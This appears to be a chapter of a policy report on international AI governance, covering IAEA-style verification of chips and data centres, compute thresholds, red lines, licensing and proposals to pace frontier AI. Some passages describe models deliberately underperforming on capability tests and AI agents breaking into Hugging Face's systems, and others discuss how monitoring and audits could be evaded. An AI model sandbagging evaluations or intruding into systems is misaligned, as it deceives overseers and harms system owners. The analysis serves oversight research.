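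Members of an international AI body could judge a country's regulation by its results rather than require one legal model. They could also let a developer from an uncertified country qualify by passing the members' tests, much as LaForge and Orr propose. This exception would make the scheme easier to defend in a trade dispute and keep American models available to countries that need them. But it would also remove much of the pressure on the developer's government to regulate, so members would have to decide how many such exceptions to allow.

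## Inspecting developers, data centres and chips

Reviewers who certify a country can read its laws and question its regulator, but they do not see what a developer is training. A government that suspected a rival of breaking an agreement would want inspectors to check on site. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, counts about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. How well the same methods would work for AI depends on what inspectors can measure.

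### How the IAEA checks a nuclear programme

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. These checks, known as safeguards, have four steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. As Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains, the list for each facility gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the material there.
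2. The agency works out how much material each facility should have left, given what came in and what went out.
3. Inspectors visit to count the items, weigh and sample some of them, and check the agency's seals and cameras.
4. If the inspectors find a breach, they report it through the Director General to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can tell the state to put things right, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

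The accounting is simple in principle. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 120 kg, it should have 480 kg left. If inspectors find only 478 kg, they have to decide whether measurement errors and residue in the pipes could explain the missing 2 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it designs its checks to detect a loss of that size.

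Inspectors also compare the state's figures with other evidence. Krawec describes three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including tips from other governments. A database gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries for their assigned countries. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to be consistent with evidence the state does not control.

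The IAEA acquired these powers over time. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and member states agreed on the model for wider inspections in the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium during the period when they were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that choose to sign it.

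Detecting a violation has not always stopped a state from building a bomb. In the early 1990s, IAEA samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage similarly concludes from Iran's case that an AI agency might be necessary for some purposes but would not settle the political conflicts between states.

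### Which steps carry over to AI

Of the IAEA's tools, declaring and counting carry over best to AI, because data centres and chips are physical objects. Krawec matched 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and judged how feasible each would be. A developer or data-centre operator could send an agency a confidential list of its chips, processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to introduce now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list. A public database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and other open information would be much easier, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports by developers fall between the two in difficulty.

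Inspection is harder to apply to AI than to nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in hours, whereas a state that wants more plutonium has to make or obtain it.

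The IAEA's compulsory inspections have never covered the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The treaty does not require these states to accept safeguards, and their voluntary agreements let them keep military sites closed. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the United States and China, and either could veto action by the Security Council if the agency found a breach.

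### Belfield's agency and Martin and Kelly's model

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops the nuclear comparison into a plan for an International AI Agency. The agency would monitor companies and computing clusters, whereas Trager's organisation would review governments. Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. His agency would set safeguards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect compliance, and promote research and shared access. He borrows the last task from the IAEA, which helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

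Belfield wants the agency to grow out of existing cooperation in five phases. National institutes would test new models, then share data and methods. Governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits. Monitors would begin with easy checks, such as whether a company had published a promised safety policy and followed it. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last phase, mainly to look for signs of tampering with monitoring equipment on the chips. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would stop members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to states that broke the safeguards.

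The first two phases have largely happened, through the testing network and its joint exercises. But the summits have not produced agreed safeguards, which the later phases need.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have said that governments do not agree on the danger, but Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply evidence about it. To the criticism that the IAEA itself failed, he replies that most assessments of the agency are favourable. Critics also object that software is intangible. Belfield argues that training a model is a physical process, even if the finished model may be intangible. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. AI chips also have fewer suppliers than nuclear goods. One to three companies handle many of the steps in making the chips, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear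 goods under export control.

Belfield's answer to the objection about software is strong for the largest training runs, but it assumes that computing power will keep driving progress. He acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would make his proposed institutions "much less motivating". He also thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of fears about espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members about one another but would tell them little about China, the rival they worry about most.

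The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published two articles on AI governance in Just Security in November 2026. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

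The first claim depends on the second because, as the two-state example showed, restraint is rational only if a state that cheats can expect to be caught and to lose more than it gains. Auditors can also examine the process of development, which Martin and Kelly emphasise, as well as count chips. This added evidence will matter more if developers need fewer chips.

### What inspectors could check

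The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists claims that one party might want to check about another, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and their results, and the amount of compute used to train or run a model. No single method covers all of these claims. The checks should not expose the model or trade secrets.

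| Method | What it observes | What it cannot show | Readiness | Secrets it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | What the chip is computing | Companies could start with their sales records | Customers and the size of their orders |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Undeclared sites, or the content of the work | Possible now, if owners admit inspectors | Equipment, layout and total capacity |
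| Monitoring built into hardware | A chip's location, connections or type of work | Activity on chips without the device | Mostly needs years of development | Little if the device is secure, a great deal if it is not |
| Review of training records | What a developer trained, and how it tested the model | Work missing from the records | Logging can start now, but audits that resist cheating are unproven | Training methods and data |
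| Interviews and whistleblowers | Concealment, plans and research that uses few chips | What staff do not know or dare not say | Ready, if the law protects them | Anything the person knows, including their identity |
| National intelligence | Construction, power supplies, purchases and communications | Most of what happens inside a building | In use | How the spying government gets its information |

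Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the broadest technical survey. They assume the cheater is a rich, capable government, so their standard is stricter than a national regulator would need for companies. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because nearly all the chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

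Belfield thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would record each transfer of an advanced chip from factory to data centre to destruction. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible, so every company in the chain would have a reason to check its buyers. The registry would place little burden on ordinary electronics, because he estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip. It would be least effective at tracking chips bought or smuggled before it began.

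Inspectors can test a chip registry without counting every chip. Suppose a data centre declares 30,000 chips, but its owner has moved 900 of them, or 3%, elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see the chips with 100 randomly chosen serial numbers, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of finding at least one missing. They could then use cameras to detect chips leaving between visits. Scher and Thiergart believe that governments could introduce such inspections immediately, and that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not yet exist.

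Showing what the chips are doing is much harder. Power use gives only a rough indication, and a determined state could try to disguise it. A promising alternative is to limit how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Large training runs need chips in different groups to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text needs little. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading any code.

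Monitoring devices could also report a chip's location. A server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. The chip can delay its reply but cannot send it faster than light. The method still fails if someone steals the secret key that the server uses to identify the chip.

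More ambitious devices would put a secure processor next to each AI chip to save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the work the owner had declared. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a current test on racks of Nvidia H100 servers, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes both failures and successes. Such testing is necessary because a flaw in the device could give a rival access to a country's most valuable computers. For the same reason, neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a device that the other has built alone.

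Auditors reviewing training records would work much like the IAEA's accountants. A data centre has a fixed number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The operator would record how it used them, auditors would verify as many of the entries as they could, and the unverified chip-hours would show how much work could have been hidden. Auditors could also rerun a sample of the recorded jobs and compare the results, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted with the code and data, and no such facility exists.

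Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services that a company offers to the public, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Those rules do not station outside evaluators inside the company on a continuing basis. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that American developers admit such evaluators and give them the same access to models in training that employees have, but no American law requires it. An evaluator working inside the company would see much more than an auditor who receives files afterwards, including whatever the company most wants to hide from competitors.

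An outside test is also of little use if the developer submits a different model from the one it uses. A secure area on the chip could confirm that the two models were identical. It would run only code that both the developer and the tester had approved, so neither could copy the other's files. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect such an area from a skilled government. They also warn that the tests are immature, which better security would not fix.

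Employees can tell inspectors about violations that computer records don't show. An engineer may know that a team has removed jobs from the log, or that managers plan to continue a banned project under another name. IAEA inspectors already interview scientists and other employees, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowing to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Both work least well where speaking to inspectors is most dangerous. An engineer in an authoritarian state who reported a secret government project would risk prison, and an agency might have to offer the engineer's family a home abroad. Inspectors would also need other evidence before acting on a tip, since a rival government could plant a false one.

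Governments can gather intelligence on AI development in other countries without anyone's permission. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to inspectors held up arms control for years, until agreements in the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and other national means. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but not the training run. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government may miss a real advance, or may mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. Intelligence is also hard to use in public, because a government that refuses to reveal its source is asking other states to take the accusation on trust. It could instead pass the tip to an agency, whose inspectors could look for evidence they could show to everyone.

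### How better algorithms change the chip count

Most of these methods work best when a dangerous training run needs a great many chips. Take a run of 10^26 operations, a common threshold for extra scrutiny in proposals and national rules, and suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an H100. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips is then

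10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000.

Algorithms improve, however, so a developer can later reach the same result with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that the amount needed falls by a factor of about six each year. After two years at that rate, the same result would take one thirty-sixth of the computing, which about 800 chips could do in 100 days.

The table shows how this affects inspectors, assuming that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The last two rows are based on a hypothetical data centre of 50,000 chips, which has 120 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a hypothetical worldwide registry of 10 million chips.

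| | Now | Same result two years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Operations** | 10^26 | about 2.8 × 10^24 |
| **Chips for 100 days** | about 29,000 | about 800 |
| **Chip-hours** | 69 million | 1.9 million |
| **Electricity** | about 40 megawatts | about 1 megawatt |
| **Share of the data centre's work that auditors must verify to rule out a hidden run** | 42% | 98% |
| **Registered chips to check for a 95% chance of noticing that enough are missing for a run** | about 1,000 | about 37,000 |

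Satellites can watch a 40-megawatt site because it is a large industrial building, but a one-megawatt site would not stand out, since many ordinary data centres use more power than that. Auditors who could verify 80% of the computing work would easily rule out a hidden training run today, but they would fall far short in two years because such a run would need much less computing. The IAEA has never had this problem because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall each year.

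A threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A regulator who examined only larger runs would have missed these models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders cannot safely infer the size of a run from the quality of the model.

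An agency could lower its threshold as algorithms improved. In the example, it would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations within two years and to about 8 × 10^22 within four. Each reduction would subject more companies, universities and countries to inspection, most of them doing harmless work, and the agency would need either far more inspectors or much less thorough checks. If it left the threshold unchanged, inspectors could find full compliance even as developers built models as dangerous as those the rule was meant to limit.

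Oversight of compute can still be useful despite the chip count. Kaplan describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The 800 chips in the example would reproduce a result that was two years old, and by then a developer with 29,000 chips and the same algorithms would be well ahead. The figure also covers only the final run, not the experiments that discovered the better methods. A newcomer would have to repeat them, steal the results or wait for someone to publish them. Counting chips is therefore a reasonable way to watch the few developers at the frontier, but it is unlikely to keep a known dangerous ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, away from everyone else for long.

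One response is to monitor all of a developer's compute use, including research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and that auditors check how much compute goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company that slows down cuts that share from 66% of its compute to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. A limit on this share would restrict the search for better algorithms as well as large training runs.

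Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra safeguards. That would be enough to show whether a company had moved most of its chips away from research, but not to rule out a small secret project. If the error covered 6% of all the work in the 50,000-chip data centre, it would be 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for almost four of the later, more efficient runs.

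In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) would also ban research that made their agreement harder to verify. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient today, but that new development methods could weaken it. A research ban would also shift much of the verification work from chip inspectors to interviewers and whistleblowers, because researchers can start developing a better algorithm without using chips.

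Inspectors can also test what a model can do, regardless of how much compute it took to train. Tests measure the danger more directly than compute thresholds do, and better algorithms do not make them obsolete. But inspectors have to know that the model exists and get access to it, and they can test it only after some of the training is done. Compute thresholds give warning before a run begins. An agency would probably need both, using chip counts to find the largest projects and tests to decide which models deserve attention.

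### How much uncertainty rivals would accept

No combination of methods would catch every violation, so governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. They faced the same choice over nuclear tests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that inspections to settle the question would also have allowed spying. The Americans and Soviets could not agree on how many inspections to permit. Their 1963 treaty banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, the kind that required intrusive checks.

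AI negotiators could make a similar bargain by starting with commitments that need little access, such as declaring the largest data centres. The nuclear case shows the drawback of this approach, since both countries went on testing underground for decades. An AI agreement limited to what satellites and chip counts can confirm might likewise push developers towards smaller, more efficient training runs.

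Opponents of any such agreement fear that one side would comply and the other would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress that AI could significantly amplify a state's power. The larger that advantage, the more a state gains by cheating and the better the checks have to be, though they do not have to be perfect. In the two-state example with a penalty of 10, tripling the gain from cheating would raise the detection rate that inspectors need from just over 30% to just over 90%.

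Inspectors might also wrongly accuse a state that was keeping the agreement. If the chance of this were 5% each year, the chance of at least one false accusation in ten years would be about 40%. The accused state would need a way to contest the finding, such as asking for a second count or having another laboratory repeat a test. *Who watches the watchers* compares 128 arms-control agreements and finds that monitoring powers and the burden of compliance tend to grow together, while the power to contest findings lags behind. Founders would have to include that power from the start if they wanted countries to stay in the agreement.

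Companies may resist inspectors as strongly as governments do. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectorate. AI developers have at least as much to lose from a leak. An agency could reduce their fears by first checking the number and location of chips, which reveals nothing about how a model works.

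The United States and China are still some way from even that. When their presidents met in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. It compares them to Cold War measures that reduced the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapons.

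The Institute for Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also calls for research on verification that both countries can trust, and cautions that the available methods differ widely in maturity. Engineers from the two countries could begin by trying to break the same monitoring device on a rack of spare chips, without either side showing the other a model.

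## Limits on development and who could trigger them

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can only report it unless somebody has the power to stop the developer. The strongest mandate states could give an international body would cover development itself. The body, or national regulators applying its rules, could forbid certain kinds of model, require developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model, or slow or halt progress across the industry. Each power needs a trigger, a fact that allows or obliges somebody to use it.

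### Compute, capability and harm as triggers

Governments can tie a limit to the compute a developer uses, to what a model can do in tests, or to harm that has already happened.

| Trigger | Earliest warning | How well governments can measure it | What people would dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute used** | Before the training run starts | Well, if they know the number of chips and the running time | Which operations count, and whether the run is dangerous at all |
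| **Capability shown in tests** | During training, once evaluators have a version to test | Roughly, because scores vary with the tasks, the tools and the testers' effort | Whether the score reflects what the model could do outside the laboratory |
| **Harm observed** | After the damage | Well for the losses, badly for the causes | What went wrong, and whether other models share the fault |

Training compute gives the earliest warning because developers plan large training runs months ahead. But it measures danger only indirectly, and as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model.

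Test results are a more direct measure of what governments fear. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, so one company may rate a risk "high" that another rates "medium". A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test to avoid having its work slowed. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that auditors could expose this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

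Harm is the hardest trigger to deny, but it also comes latest. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face's records of the break-in show about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days. The break-in did act as a trigger of a sort, since Sam Altman said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But OpenAI alone made that choice, and experts still disagree about whether the break-in was caused by poor engineering or something worse in the models.

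An agreement could use compute to decide which developers must test their models, and test results to decide when they must slow down. A serious incident could also trigger a slowdown, in case the tests missed a danger.

### Red lines and licences

A red line is a prohibition that applies whatever the benefits of crossing it. In September 2025, the French AI safety group CeSIA and the policy organisation The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

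The organisers give examples of possible limits but endorse none in particular. Governments might ban handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, deploying a model that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or building one that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation. A treaty would harmonise the rules, national regulators would license models and punish violations, and an international technical body would check compliance.

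Another of their examples would ban AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. Read literally, this ban might rule out any open-weight model capable of acting on its own, because nobody can switch off thousands of downloaded copies. Governments that want to keep such models would have to word the ban more narrowly.

In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, governments had reached no such agreement. The deadline was unrealistic even by the organisers' own timetable, in which the last step for 2026 was a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. The campaign has had some success in narrowing the subject. Participants at six workshops in five countries repeatedly identified the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

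With a red line, a regulator usually has to show that a developer crossed it, while a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* argued that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, safe to deploy. Bengio compared this to the licensing of medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and said that developers should also have to carry liability insurance.

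Bengio's first test is harder than his second because there is no model to examine before training. Experts would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. Insurance would give companies a financial reason to be careful, but no insurer could pay for the worst disasters. Governments face the same problem with nuclear power, and many cap what an operator has to pay for an accident. Bengio did not say who would grant the licences, but national regulators could do it under common rules, as they do for pilots.

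### Slowing the frontier

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which had 1,224 signatures at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter played down the danger of extinction.

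In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. By pacing, he means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm it.

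In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Pacing the frontier would mean blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The speed limits would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

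On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a cap would need a measure of intelligence that still works above the human level.

Before anyone can enforce a slower pace, they have to define it. The AI Futures Project compared several ways:

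- **Shares of compute.** A company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Publication removes much of the reason to disguise other work as safety research, since competitors would get the results too. A company could still cheat by having a customer generate training data and buying it back, so the rules would have to forbid that.
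- **The age of models.** Developers could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows progress most when AI is speeding up research most. Auditors would have to tell research from other work.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow 1% a month. Regulators could then reward safer methods instead of slowing everybody equally. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the rule against a company it disliked.

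A company that stayed exactly at the 1% limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year. The AI Futures Project contrasts this limit with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. It proposes the higher limit because it thinks an unregulated race would be far more dangerous.

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. They would not negotiate a speed of development. The signs could include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in computing.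 The countries would slow or pause these steps before a model reached the dangerous capability.

The idea suits the two rival governments because neither has to accept the other's views on privacy, censorship or military AI. But words such as "rapid" and "unusual" would be hard to define. Negotiators would have to set a numerical threshold for each sign, and each government would know which threshold its own developers were about to reach.

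### A halt lasting decades

MIRI's technical governance team published the most restrictive of the main proposals in November 2025. In it, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They want to stop its development until somebody can build it safely, which might take decades.

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. These limits are low enough that the developer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, could not legally train it again. Existing models could stay in use.

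Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A small secret cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily but could hardly break the ban by itself.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit others. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Members would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, since otherwise better algorithms would make ever smaller training runs dangerous. Scher and colleagues think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. If a state defied the agreement,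 members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its project.

The restrictions would end only after conditions improved. One condition might be that researchers had built a record, over several years, of solving the problems of keeping AI under human control. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, ends America's technological lead and currently has no political support. They suggest starting with openness and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages.

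### A model crosses the threshold

The signatories of the September Call want an institution that can "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that China's UN ambassador has also asked for emergency response mechanisms. The following imaginary case uses illustrative deadlines and figures to show what the procedure would have to settle.

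Suppose member states have agreed to act if a model can, without human help, succeed in at least 20% of simulated attacks on well-defended computer networks. Evaluators working inside a company test an unfinished model, and it succeeds in 13 of 50 attacks, or 26%.

On day 0, the evaluators and the company tell the national regulator within hours. The company stops training the model, cuts its internet access and lets only testers use it. These steps have to be automatic. The whole attack on Hugging Face took five days, so if governments had to meet first, the limits could take effect after the damage was done.

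In the United States, this first step would currently depend on the company's goodwill. No federal law requires developers to report dangerous capabilities, and the White House accord of September sets no reporting deadlines, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains.

On day 1, the regulator tells an international secretariat and every member which threshold the model crossed and whether it could have reached outside computers, but not how the attacks worked. Washington could also warn Beijing through the incident-reporting channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September. But The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) described the planned channel as covering AI incidents that reach the level of national security, so a bad test result with no victim might not qualify.

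**On days 2 to 6**, testers from two national institutes, one of them foreign, work at the company's premises and run 200 new simulated attacks. They need the larger test because chance can strongly affect a result based on 50 attempts. A model whose true success rate is only 15% would score 20% or more about one time in five with 50 attempts, but only about 3% of the time with 200. The larger test also makes a dangerous model less likely to pass. A model with a true rate of 25% would score below 20% about 16% of the time with 50 attempts and 4% with 200.

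If six developers each ran the short test four times a year on models with a true rate of 15%, they would set off about five false alarms a year. Each time, the developer would lose a week on one model. A false alarm would pass the second test and reach the governments only about once in six years.

Few institutes could do this work in five days. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, many of the people with the most technical knowledge work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models.

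On day 7, the second test confirms the result, and the secretariat convenes the members online. They can keep the model locked up for 30 days, require better protection against theft, and order other developers with similar models to run the same test. They can also have the testers tell software makers which flaws the model exploited, so that the makers can fix them before anyone else has an equally capable model.

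On day 8, the national regulator turns the decision into a legal order, since only it has authority over the company. If it refuses, the other members' only recourse is the trade penalties described earlier.

On day 38, the order lapses unless the members renew it. Without a fixed end date, a temporary hold could become a permanent ban that nobody had agreed to. To resume training or release the model, the company has to show that its safeguards hold against testers who try to break them.

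None of the main proposals covers the whole sequence.

| Proposal | What it provides in this emergency | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines campaign | A prohibition, national penalties and an international body to check the result | Where the line is, and what to do about a doubtful result |
| September Call | A meeting of states | Who confirms the result, what states may order and how soon |
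| Bengio's licensing | Independent experts who judge the model before training and before deployment | Who grants licences, and what happens if a model becomes dangerous between the two decisions |
| Amodei's legislation | Evaluators on site, and a power to block training or deployment | How to stop a developer outside American jurisdiction |
| Wagman's pact | Brakes that both governments have accepted in advance | The numbers that set off the brakes |
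| Scher and colleagues' draft | A US-Chinese council, and inspectors with access to the chips | How to control the use of a dangerous model that already exists |

The last gap exists because Scher and colleagues want to stop developers before they train a dangerous model, since controls on its use afterwards would have to be more intrusive. If their low compute limits failed to prevent such a model, members would have to negotiate those controls during the emergency.

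### Would limits reward those who break them?

A developer that ignores a limit gains on those that respect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The problem also exists within a single country. Leicht argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that if one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

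Wagman responds that checks do not have to be perfect, as long as cheating is likely enough to be detected and the consequences are serious enough. The two-state example leads to the same conclusion. American limits would also slow the Chinese developers who learn from American models, and the AI Futures Project adds that those developers would find less worth stealing.

China's government rejects the idea for now, and its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". Singer expects this could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Trager already lists Tencent, a large Chinese developer, among the companies whose agents have broken into computer systems.

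Cheating threatens a long halt much more than a short hold. If a secret project has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, its chance of success is about 10% over five years and 45% over thirty. During a 30-day hold on one model, a rival gains at most a month. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

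### Would limits protect the present leaders?

Companies that ask for limits on their own industry invite suspicion. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they would stay ahead if everyone slowed down by the same proportion.

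The effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. If regulators cap how capable any model may be, the leading companies have to wait at the cap while others catch up. A rule on shares of compute leaves the companies' ranking roughly unchanged. The ban on large training runs in MIRI's draft protects incumbents most directly, since a company that already owns a model above the limit can keep selling it, while no newcomer may train an equal. Members could reduce this advantage by requiring the owners to license those models to others on fair terms.

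A high threshold would spare small companies the cost of a licence. There is also a wider fear that regulation would concentrate power. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

### Too early or too late

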